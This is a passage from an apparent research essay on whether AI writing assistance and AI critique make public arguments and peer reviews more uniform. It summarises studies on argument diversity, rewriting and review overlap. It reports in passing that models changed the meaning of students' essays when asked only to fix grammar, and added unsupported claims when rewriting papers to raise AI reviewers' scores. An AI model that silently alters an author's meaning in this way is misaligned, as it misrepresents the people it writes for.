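A more direct method is to identify the arguments and count how many recur. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues had a model read each essay, write down its main argument and sub-arguments, and then label pairs of arguments as equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap or different. The first two labels count as substantial overlap. An argument is unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other argument in its group, and the unique rate is the share of arguments that are unique.

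Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so a fair comparison has to use samples of the same size. Call the number of arguments in the group n and the sample size m. For each argument i, let dᵢ be the number of others that it substantially overlaps with. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected unique rate in a sample is then

U = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

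where Σ means adding up the fraction for every argument in the group. Each fraction is the probability that an argument finds no match among the m − 1 others drawn with it.

A unique rate means little without its sample size, because the same essays can give different rates at different sizes. If two of five essays about bus fares share a main argument and the other three have no match, the unique rate in a sample of all five is 60 percent. In samples of three, the three unmatched essays are still always unique. Each of the matching essays can be grouped with two of the other four in six ways, and three of those leave out its match, so it is unique half the time. The average rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5, or 80 percent.

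A low unique rate shows that arguments recur, but it doesn't measure how many different arguments there are. Ten essays that form five matching pairs contain five different arguments, yet their unique rate is zero, the same as if all ten made one argument. It also helps to know how many of the available arguments a group covers, which Kim and colleagues measured.

### People and models in the same debates

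Kim and colleagues took their human essays from two sources. The *New York Times* used to run Room for Debate, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. *Boston Review*, a political magazine, publishes forums in which commissioned writers respond to a lead essay in about three times as many words. Kim and colleagues used 195 of the debates and 61 of the forums, with 1,487 essays in all, and left out questions whose answers change quickly with events. They put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7.

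The researchers first gave the models only the question. They asked each model several times and took one representative main argument from its answers, so the main-argument figures measure how much models from different companies agree.

| Unique rate | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
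| Sub-arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

About two in three *New York Times* writers made a main argument that nobody else in the debate made, but models almost never did. The models' arguments were rarely strange, since 77 percent substantially overlapped with something a human had written in the same debate. In the debate about cleanliness, all five models gave the same moderate advice, as did two of the nine human writers. One of the other writers said that standards of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings, and another said that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

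The sub-argument figures come from a smaller set of 16 debates and 16 forums in which several writers had defended the same main argument. Using the same main argument matters because people who disagree about the conclusion will naturally give different reasons. Even with the same conclusion, the human writers' reasons varied far more than the models' and were more specific. One writer cited Hurricane Sandy to show what happens when a city neglects flood protection, and another wanted cycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often appealed to unnamed research or recommended a "continuum of support". Models tend to leave out evidence like the nurse's account of patients who miss appointments at her clinic, which no other columnist has.

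In debates with two clear sides, the models also took a strong position less often than people did (63.4 against 76.1 percent of essays). These figures are rough, because an AI judge labelled the essays and agreed with a human on only 14 of 20. The models were somewhat more likely than people to support the proposition under debate (56.1 against 49.7 percent). Their essays were also more uniform in structure, and moved from a supporting paragraph straight to a proposal more than twice as often as human essays did.

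Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. Unique rates rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, higher than the human rate. But each model still covered only about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments. All five models together covered 73.9 percent, including nearly every argument that several people had made and about two-thirds of those that only one person had made.

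Depending on the model, between 40 and 52 percent of these main arguments matched nothing in the human essays. One model argued that extreme standards of cleanliness are a barrier to human connection, a point none of the nine people made. Some of these additions may be valuable and others filler, and a count of unique arguments can't distinguish them. Requests for variety raised strength of stance only to 66.4 percent.

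The models got more help in a third condition, where each received a human writer's main argument, a short biography and a description of the tone, and wrote the essay as that person. This is closer to what happens when someone with an opinion asks for help arguing it. Yet when one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4 percent of its sub-arguments were unique on average. The model had no information about these people's experiences beyond what it was given.

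The automated evaluators' preference for common arguments may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues showed six evaluators human essays from the same debate, and those with a common main argument beat those with a unique one in 59 to 75 percent of debates. Some of the evaluators were reward models, which stand in for human judges by scoring a model's answers during training. Common arguments may be better on average, since many people can arrive at a good idea independently. Consistent with this, an evaluator designed to judge argument quality also preferred common arguments, though less strongly than most of the others did. A critic with the same preference might steer the nurse away from her unusual argument and towards a familiar one, but Kim and colleagues did not ask the models to criticise anything.

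The nurse also starts with a finished draft, for which she chose the side, main argument and evidence herself. The figures would apply to critique only if models converge on the same objections and fixes, as they do on the same arguments, and if authors then accept them.

The human figures probably overstate the diversity of ordinary public argument. Editors invite debate contributors they expect to disagree and to make different points, while a letters page would contain much more repetition. But even if ordinary writers had only half the invited writers' unique rate for main arguments, their rate would be about 33 percent, still nearly ten times that of the models.

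The use of an AI judge worries me less than it might.

It agreed with each of two human annotators on whether the main arguments in a pair substantially overlapped in 93 of 100 pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 90. The models' memory of the original debates doesn't explain the result either. In the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which took place after the models' training data ended, 84.0 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'.

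### People who write with AI

The gap is much smaller when people and models work together. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who used AI in creative work, and found that using it made their output more similar by a small but statistically reliable margin. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, reports a difference of d = 0.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen piece made without AI would be of its own, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

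The effect was stronger on tasks that limited which ideas would fit than on open-ended ones. An op-ed on a set question has such limits, which is a reason to expect some narrowing there. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity may last after people stop using the AI. PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes them comparing it to fixation, in which people struggle to think beyond an example they have seen. An AI critic's suggested fix could act as such an example. But the studies cover creative work with AI in general, so their average can't show what happens when the AI only comments on an argument.

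The largest body of evidence on style comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. They scored the complexity of each text's language and tracked the variation in scores month by month. The variation declined in all three kinds of text after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been declining in the abstracts. Growth in AI use predicted the decline for stories and abstracts, but not clearly for news.

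To test the cause, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts written by people before ChatGPT existed. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent, which means the standard deviation fell by about 11 to 29 percent. The effect depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose, though chance could explain that. These models are old. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also suggests that text a model edits has a less recognisable style than text it writes from scratch.

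Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewrites kept the content, because 87 percent of the similarity scores between original and rewritten texts were above 0.95. Those scores come from embeddings, which can place opposite sides of a question close together. They are good evidence that a rewritten text kept its topic, but weaker evidence that it made the same argument with the same force. The Indian participant's comment, which came back in favour of same-sex marriage, might also have scored high.

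Readers can also learn something about an author from style. After the rewriting, programs trained to predict authors' traits from their writing were about six percentage points less accurate and more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. Authors who write their own revisions should mostly avoid these effects.

### Convergence by correction and by default

A loss of diversity isn't always bad. Suppose ten columnists write in favour of free buses. Each gives two reasons of their own, and all ten also claim that collecting fares costs the bus company more than the fares bring in. This claim is false, and they all got it from a press release. Each columnist asks an AI model for criticism, the model points out the mistake, and all ten drop the claim.

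Twenty of the original thirty reasons were unique, a rate of 67 percent. After the critique, all twenty remaining reasons are unique, so the ten columns have become more diverse. But suppose ten opponents of free buses had been writing all along that fares bring in more than they cost. Readers used to find both that claim and its opposite in the newspaper, and now they find only that claim. The newspaper has become less diverse on that question, but nobody has reason to want the lost diversity back.

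The strongest argument for wanting it back is that some readers have also seen the press release, and if the columnists silently drop the claim, those readers never see anyone refute it. That is a real loss, but a sentence explaining the mistake would serve them better than ten columns repeating it.

In another version of the example, each columnist begins with three sound reasons that nobody else has. All ten get the same suggestion from the model, that the column would be stronger if it proposed a trial on one route. Each columnist cuts a reason to make room for the trial, so the unique rate falls from 100 to 67 percent and the debate loses ten sound reasons.

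The first case is convergence by correction, in which authors come to agree because the critic has shown them a real mistake. The second is convergence by default, in which they come to agree because they all received the same suggestion, although other choices would have been as good. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the columnists had consulted ten different competent critics. The columnists would still have dropped the false claim, because any critic who checked the bus company's accounts would have found the error, but it is unlikely that all ten critics would have proposed a trial on one route.

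The same test applies when the critic is wrong. If a model mistakenly tells ten authors that a true claim is false and they all remove it, each may believe they corrected an error. Other critics would not have made that mistake, so the columns have converged only because their authors shared that critic.

The agreement among models in *Argument Collapse* may partly reflect the correction of mistakes. All five models may recommend moderate hygiene because moderate hygiene is right. This must be part of the explanation for some questions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured diversity but not quality. But when several arguments can be sound at once, agreement on one is not evidence that the others are mistaken. For example, the models' answer doesn't refute or even address the writer who discussed religious purification.

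Some standardization is useful even when it corrects no error. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) worry about narrowing in language, perspective and reasoning, but they grant that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. If every columnist defined "free buses" differently, readers could hardly compare their arguments. A critic that persuaded all the columnists to adopt one definition would help, even if another definition would have worked as well. Convergence by default is more harmful when it removes reasons, because a group weighing a decision needs to hear them.

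A single comment can produce both kinds of convergence. The model's objection to the nurse's claim that free buses "will end congestion downtown" was right, and any careful critic would have raised it. If a hundred authors make that claim and all withdraw it, they have converged by correction. They have also converged by default if they all then write that free buses would take some cars off the streets at rush hour because that sentence was in the model's comment.

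## Whether criticism narrows arguments as rewriting does

People who worry that AI critique will make public argument more alike usually reason from research on AI writing. They argue that models write alike and authors adopt what models propose, so columns by authors who consult models will become alike too. The first premise is well supported. When Kim and colleagues gave five models only a question, almost every main argument a model made was also made by at least one other model.

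The second premise is the doubtful one. In most of the research, models propose text, which authors adopt by leaving it in. But authors can refuse a criticism, as the nurse did with the one about slow buses, or answer it in their own way. She could have answered the one about lost fares by proposing a parking levy, describing a city that absorbed the cost, or admitting that she didn't know.

Even access to a model that can write for people doesn't always make their texts more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic such as carbon capture and write an essay on it, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI was 22 percentage points higher in the group allowed to use it. Yet the average similarity of that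 group's essays, measured by embeddings, was only 0.003 above the other group's 0.788, a difference that chance could explain. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent had worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, rather than having it write the essay for them. But all the students on a topic had the same introductory reading, so their essays may already have been too alike for AI to make much difference.

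### People who chose how to use a model

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares people who had a model write for them with people who only consulted it. The researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. They then split the 55 by how much of the essay the model had generated, using each person's own estimate checked against the chat transcript. The 28 light users had generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model, and the other 27 were heavy users. Twelve people declined to have the model generate any of their essay.

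A second model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Heavy users stayed neutral 68.9 percent more often than people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40 percent of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 68 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. On a map of embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area that none of the human essays occupied. They contained more appeals to statistics and expert opinion and about half as many pronouns, which suggests that fewer of them drew on the writer's own life. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

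Light users' essays covered much the same area of the map as those written without AI, and light users gave similar ratings for voice and creativity. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that some ways of using a model leave the writer's meaning intact.

This finding is encouraging for AI critique, but participants chose how to use the model, so it does not establish that light use was harmless or that heavy use caused the neutrality. People with no particular view about money have more reason to let the model write the essay than people with firm views do, so the heavy users might have written more neutral essays even without AI.

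Random assignment applies only to the comparison between all 55 people who had a model and the 45 who did not. If the light users were neutral exactly as often as the people without AI, the whole AI group would have been neutral about a third more often, and chance could well produce a difference that large in groups this small. The study also had too few light users, 28, to rule out a modest effect of light use.

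The light users also used the model in very different ways, as three of their transcripts show. In one, a participant asked how money leads to happiness, and the model gave seven reasons, each under its own heading. The participant's essay is in ordinary, personal prose, but its main paragraphs cover basic needs, experiences and freedom, three of the seven headings. If a hundred people did this, their wording would vary but their sub-arguments would all come from one list, and comparing the essays' embeddings might barely detect this loss of diversity.

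Another participant pasted in a draft and asked for criticism of its "clarity of thought", but the model responded with replacement sentences, several of which ended up in the essay. In the final version, "witnessing breathtaking moments, or simply enjoying nature" replaced a mention of laughing at a great joke with family. A third participant also asked for feedback on a draft, an essay about the burdens of managing $50 million. The model mostly agreed and elaborated, and the essay kept its original voice. Two people are too few to generalize from.

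### The same feedback with different revisers

A second analysis by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection by keeping the criticism the same and changing who acts on it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote op-ed-style essays about self-driving cars. A human expert commented on each draft, on everything from word choice to claims and evidence, and the student revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts using the same comments, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

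The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in many different directions. The models' revisions shifted them much further, and mostly in the same direction regardless of the model. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while the students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5 percent.

Some edits changed the student's argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the quoted claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still said that America is not ready, but only until the cars can be introduced efficiently. The reason now supports the cars and contradicts the conclusion. A student who skimmed the new version for spelling could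 easily miss the reversal.

Abdulhai and colleagues stress that models altered meaning even when asked only to correct grammar, but in the main version of the test the models also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned content. Without the comments, the grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far. Measured with one embedding model, the average shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. The instruction that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. A writer who asks a model just to fix the grammar therefore risks less change in meaning than the main result suggests, although models still occasionally reverse the meaning of a sentence, which is a serious fault.

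The students' results are more relevant to AI critique than the models', because the students received criticism and wrote their own revisions. Their revisions did not converge. The models' revisions did, even though the models worked from the same comments, so the comments alone cannot explain the convergence. This is the best available reason to think that the uniformity comes mainly from the reviser.

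But each student got comments that a human expert had written for that essay. A model commenting on 86 essays about self-driving cars might have made the same few points to most of the students, and those who followed its advice might have moved in the same direction. The students' changes may also have been small partly because they ignored much of the expert's advice.

### Writing for the critic

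In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an AI reviewer assess 60 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They then gave each paper and its review to a model, which rewrote the whole paper, and had AI reviewers score the new version. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the text, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The papers also became more similar to one another, with the average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rising 6.5 percent, from 0.497 to 0.529. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedges ("may", "typically") and more words of emphasis ("strong", "robust"). Those that went beyond style were mostly interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support.

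Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new prose may have been clearer. The rise in similarity is also hard to interpret. If the rewritten introductions were longer, length alone would have made their embeddings more similar. And because models did all the revising, the experiment can't separate the effect of similar criticism from the effect of similar prose. Similar prose probably accounts for most of the rise, given what models did to the students' essays.

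If an AI reviewer helps decide which papers are accepted, even authors who write every word themselves gain by learning what it scores highly. Learning what one human reviewer likes helps less, because the next may dislike it. In this study, rewriting raised average scores from all three reviewing models, though the effect tended to be smaller with Claude than with the two GPT models. Authors who write for the same AI reviewer may therefore make the same choices without copying any AI text or reading one another's work.

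The nurse's chatbot plays no part in deciding whether the newspaper prints her column, so she has less incentive to satisfy it. She may still keep revising until it raises no more objections, because that feels like a sign that the column is finished. The pressure to satisfy a model would be much greater if the newspaper used one to screen submissions, or if a forum displayed an automated score beside each post.

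When authors revise to satisfy the same AI critic, the harm from their arguments becoming more alike depends on which changes end its objections. A tool that flags an error in a proof until the author fixes it makes proofs more alike only by removing errors. But if a model stops objecting once a column says that critics have raised valid concerns, columnists have a reason to add that sentence and no reason to answer the concerns.

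Authors can also have incentives to differ. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one trial in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote pitches for a camera. Half of the writers in each trial had an AI assistant. Some could win a bonus for originality relative to the other writers, and the rest could earn one for technical quality. Among people who wrote pitches with AI, those rewarded for originality produced more diverse texts than those rewarded for quality, but less diverse texts than people writing alone. The stories showed the same tendency, but it could be due to chance. Writers rewarded for originality still consulted the model but kept less of its text, and their work was of somewhat lower technical quality.

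An opinion editor who already has six columns about free buses needs something new from a seventh, so the nurse has a similar incentive to stand out. A student revising for a grade usually has no such incentive, which is one reason classroom experiments may exaggerate how much op-eds converge. But Jo and Raghavan found that people with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts. Practice did not seem to teach them to resist those suggestions, so routine use may not reduce convergence.

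### How AI wording changes readers' picture of the author

Texts can also converge in the impression they give of their authors. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political propositions each. For every proposition, the writers rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own paragraph.

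The writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

About 10,000 other people, who were not told that AI might be involved, then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 characteristics. The table gives some of the average differences, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

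| Characteristic | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative text | +23.4 |
| Optimistic writer | +9.6 |
| Clear text | +9.5 |
| Confident writer | +7.8 |
| Extreme political opinion | +4.5 |
| Angry writer | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that writers who used AI were richer and better educated.

On 22 of the 29 characteristics, the AI-assisted paragraphs received more uniform ratings than the human ones, partly because AI changed readers' impressions most where the writer's own paragraph had been weakest. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. Readers can give less weight to a writer who admits to being unsure, but they lose this way of judging arguments if everyone sounds sure.

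Most writers said they would not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned another group of writers about such effects, the warning did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. The researchers also tried generating several paragraphs and selecting the one that best preserved the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The selection also made writers seem less confident and clear, qualities they had liked in the AI text.

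In two further experiments with 8,798 new readers, those who had 20 pence to keep or entrust to a paragraph's author gave 1.56 pence more when the text was AI-assisted. AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. AI-assisted text was not detectably more persuasive where AI had barely changed the impression of the writer. A columnist who wants to persuade people therefore has a reason to accept changes that misrepresent her.

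AI made these writers sound more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues' heavy users became more neutral, perhaps because the models were given different things to work with. Röttger and colleagues' models received a position and argued for it. When the participant asked Abdulhai and colleagues' model an open question about money, it replied that the relationship is complex. Models may overstate a position they are given and hedge when they aren't given one. A model that comments on a column could do either. The nurse's chatbot told her that a claim was too strong, but another might advise a hesitant author to sound more certain.

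A model worded all of the AI-assisted paragraphs, so the figures in the table don't apply to someone who takes only comments. The average change was smaller when the writer supplied more, at 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. An author who writes every word might still reproduce some of the effect by following advice to sound more confident.

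### How often authors take advice

Writers accept comments much less often than they accept finished text. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiment on conference reviews, reviewers adopted 17.7 percent of the AI agent's comments. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom did not revise their work after receiving AI feedback. Students may also reject comments on content when they believe the system has misunderstood them.

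Refusals reduce convergence more than one might expect, because two columns share a suggested change only if both authors adopt it. If a model makes the same suggestion to everyone, and each author independently adopts it with probability p, both authors will adopt it in p² of pairs. When p is 17.7 percent, that is about 3 percent of pairs. When p is 63 percent, the rate at which Röttger and colleagues' writers preferred the AI paragraph, it is about 40 percent. The two rates come from very different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

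A critic usually makes several comments. If everyone received the same five, the chance that two authors would adopt at least one in common is 1 − (1 − p²)⁵, or about 15 percent at the lower rate. The true figure would probably be higher because authors, like the nurse, tend to accept comments that are easy to deal with and reject those that threaten the whole argument, so their choices will often coincide. Authors who adopt the same comment can still answer it differently, unless the model has also supplied the answer.

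No experiment from 2025 or 2026 has randomly assigned people writing public arguments to receive criticism alone, a rewrite or nothing, and then measured the diversity of their arguments. In the closest experiment, reported in *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. They randomly assigned participants to a model that asked questions about their idea, one that suggested improvements, one that rewrote the idea, an ordinary chatbot, or no AI. Rewriting improved the quality of the ideas but made them less diverse, and people felt the ideas were less their own. Questions also improved quality, and preserved or increased diversity. A second experiment, in which 640 people devised product ideas, supported the overall pattern, although the results for suggestions were less consistent.

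This is the best evidence that the form of a model's help affects diversity. A question about an idea is like a comment that points out a fault and leaves the author to fix it, while a suggestion is like a comment that includes the fix. But columnists may respond to questions differently from people developing ideas for a car sensor, because columnists take a side and have opponents to answer.

Other experiments suggest that advice can narrow ideas even when it contains no finished text. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants had less diverse ideas when a model gave them strategies for generating ideas, both during the help and afterwards. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues found in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) that people who got short feedback from one assistant while writing had slightly more similar ideas than people without AI (similarity of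 0.748 against 0.735).

Timing may explain part of the difference between these results and those of the students who revised finished drafts. Kumar and colleagues' participants had five minutes for each essay and could consult the assistant before deciding what to say. The nurse already had a main argument when she opened the chat window, so a comment is less likely to make her replace it. Someone who has no argument yet and asks the model what to say about free buses will see its reasons first.

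## Whether AI critics overlook the same things

A blind spot is a kind of fault or consideration that a critic regularly fails to raise, while a random miss is a fault that the same critic would have caught on another day. If the nurse's column gives a percentage that doesn't match the figures beside it and her chatbot misses the mistake, a different chatbot will probably find it. But suppose drivers on the hospital route stopped asking patients for fares years ago, and nobody has written about it. This weakens her claim that fares keep her patients at home, but no model has learned it, so she could consult five of them without finding out.

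Adding critics helps catch errors that each one misses by chance, but not errors that they all consistently overlook. If critics independently miss half of all arithmetic slips, two of them together miss a quarter and three miss an eighth. When most columnists consult the same few models, every column on a subject could omit the same consideration, and nothing in the newspaper would alert readers to the omission.

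Researchers can look for shared blind spots only where several critics have commented on the same text. People's chats with models are private, and newspapers don't publish their editors' comments on drafts. But ICLR and some other conferences publish three or four dated reviews of each paper, including reviews from before ChatGPT. This makes scientific reviewing the best place to measure shared blind spots, though it differs from public argument in two important ways. Papers have standard parts, such as experiments and comparisons with earlier methods, which invite standard objections. Reviewers are also experts who can discard a model's bad points and add their own, while the nurse gets the model's comments unfiltered.

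### Critique overlap

Critique overlap is the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter review. If one review lists six problems, another lists eight, and two problems appear in both, the overlap is 2/6, or 33 percent. If every problem in the shorter review also appears in the longer one, the overlap is 100 percent, and the shorter review adds nothing new for the author.

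Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, applied this measure to reviews from three conferences and five journal sources. The model GPT-6 Luna listed the criticisms in each review, then grouped those that a single fix to the paper could address. For example, two complaints that a method might fail on larger models count as one problem, while complaints about two different missing comparisons count as two.

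From 2020 to 2025, overlap at ICLR stayed between 8.9 and 10.8 percent. It was 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference and 21.3 percent for the 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in November 2026. Only the last two figures are directly comparable, because they come from the same stage of reviewing. Overlap also rose in the latest cycles at NeurIPS and ICML, though by much less.

Although overlap nearly doubled, authors received only slightly fewer distinct criticisms. A paper's three reviews together raised 19.0 distinct problems, down from 19.9 a year earlier. Reviews still contained about seven criticisms each, but a third review added an average of 5.46 new problems to the other two, down from 6.12.

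Gusev ran MELD, a program that detects AI-written text, on all the reviews to see whether AI was involved. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The reviews compared have to be of the same paper, because a paper with one glaring fault will get similar reviews from anybody.

Style explains only a small part of the gap. Two reviews in the same AI prose could be easier to match, so Luna reworded pairs of human reviews from 600 older papers while keeping their content. Polishing the reviews raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them completely from an outline raised it by 0.9.

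The detector might also have been more likely to flag reviewers who raise common objections with or without AI. To test this, Gusev took reviews from before ChatGPT and treated the 45 percent with the highest detector scores as if MELD had flagged them. Those reviews did not overlap noticeably more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped less. With a second detector, GigaCheck, the gap was 5.4 points for 2026 and 2027.

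The matching is still a weakness because no person checked which criticisms Luna grouped together. Three other models repeated the whole procedure on a sample and found a similar rise at ICLR, but if all four models make the same mistakes about which criticisms describe the same problem, comparing their results would not reveal this.

Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take their points from a model and write them up in their own words, which no detector can identify. The nurse used her chatbot in much the same way. If Gusev is right, authors who write every word themselves can still make the same points as each other.

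The study does not establish that AI caused the rise, because there are other possible explanations. ICLR changed "weaknesses" to "critical weaknesses" on its 2027 review form, which may have steered reviewers towards the same major faults. The number of papers in the sample doubled in a year, so the conference presumably recruited many reviewers with less experience. Reviewers who use AI may also be busier, and busy people may raise the obvious points with or without it. The detectors also disagree about whether AI use grew. MELD flagged 45 percent of reviews in 2026 and 63 percent in 2027, while GigaCheck flagged about 17 percent in both years.

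In a 2026 randomized trial, ICML assigned papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned LLMs in peer review or to one that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), as summarized by Gusev, reports that reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer when limited use was allowed, while scores and decisions hardly changed.

This is reassuring about who gets published, but it is weak evidence about blind spots. The permissive policy allowed LLMs only for help with understanding papers and polishing text, and 22.5 percent of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway, so the two groups' behavior differed less than the policies did. Reviewers' reasons can also converge without changing their scores. Gusev could not check for that because the public records do not show which policy applied to which review.

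### Reviews written entirely by models

When models review papers by themselves, researchers don't have to guess who used AI. In the most careful study of this kind, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

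The models did well individually. The scientists rated 60 percent of GPT-5.2's points as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But two AI reviewers were more likely than two human reviewers to make the same criticism. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another, 21 percent of the AI pairs matched, compared with 3 percent of the human pairs.

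These figures count pairs of points, so the 21 percent is not comparable with Gusev's 21.3 percent. They also exaggerate the contrast between models and people, because longer lists tend to produce lower percentages. The AI reviewers, limited to five points, made 4.2 on average, while the human reviewers made 8.8. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25 percent, but two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11 percent.

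Another result from the same study is a better test of shared blind spots. On average, one AI reviewer raised 36 percent of the human reviewers' points that the scientists had rated as correct, significant and well supported. Three models together would have raised 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 percent, if they had missed points independently, and still only 36 percent if they had all missed the same ones. They raised 59 percent, so adding a second and third model helped, but clearly less than it would have if their misses had been independent.

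Part of the shortfall arises because some points are harder than others for any critic, and because the models were limited to five points and had to leave some out. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.4, make up to fifteen points, the share of good human points it raised rose from 27 to 42 percent. A user who asks a chatbot for more objections may therefore get some that it would otherwise have omitted, and those omissions are not blind spots.

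The models were better at finding weak passages than at identifying what was wrong with them. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 percent of cases. An author who consults three models may learn that a paragraph needs work without learning what an expert would object to.

Two other studies also found less variety among AI reviews than among human ones. According to Gusev, *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored several automated systems on the diversity of their reviews, which evidently depended heavily on the system's design. Models specially trained to write reviews scored about 0.01 to 0.02, the most varied system scored 0.31, and human committees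 scored 0.43.

### Similar reviews of different papers

Overlap between reviews of the same paper matters to an author who asks two models about one draft. When many authors each ask the same model about their own drafts, it matters more whether the model gives them all the same comments. Baumann and colleagues used embeddings to measure both kinds of similarity in reviews that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of 60 ICLR papers.

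| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT), 0.553 (Claude) |

Stock questions explain some of the similarity between reviews of different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, and "if not, can you comment on" appeared in GPT's reviews of 13.3 percent. Such questions can be useful, but a critic can ask them without having understood the paper. If a model asked every columnist how a proposal would work on a larger scale, many would add a paragraph on scale even if their columns didn't need one.

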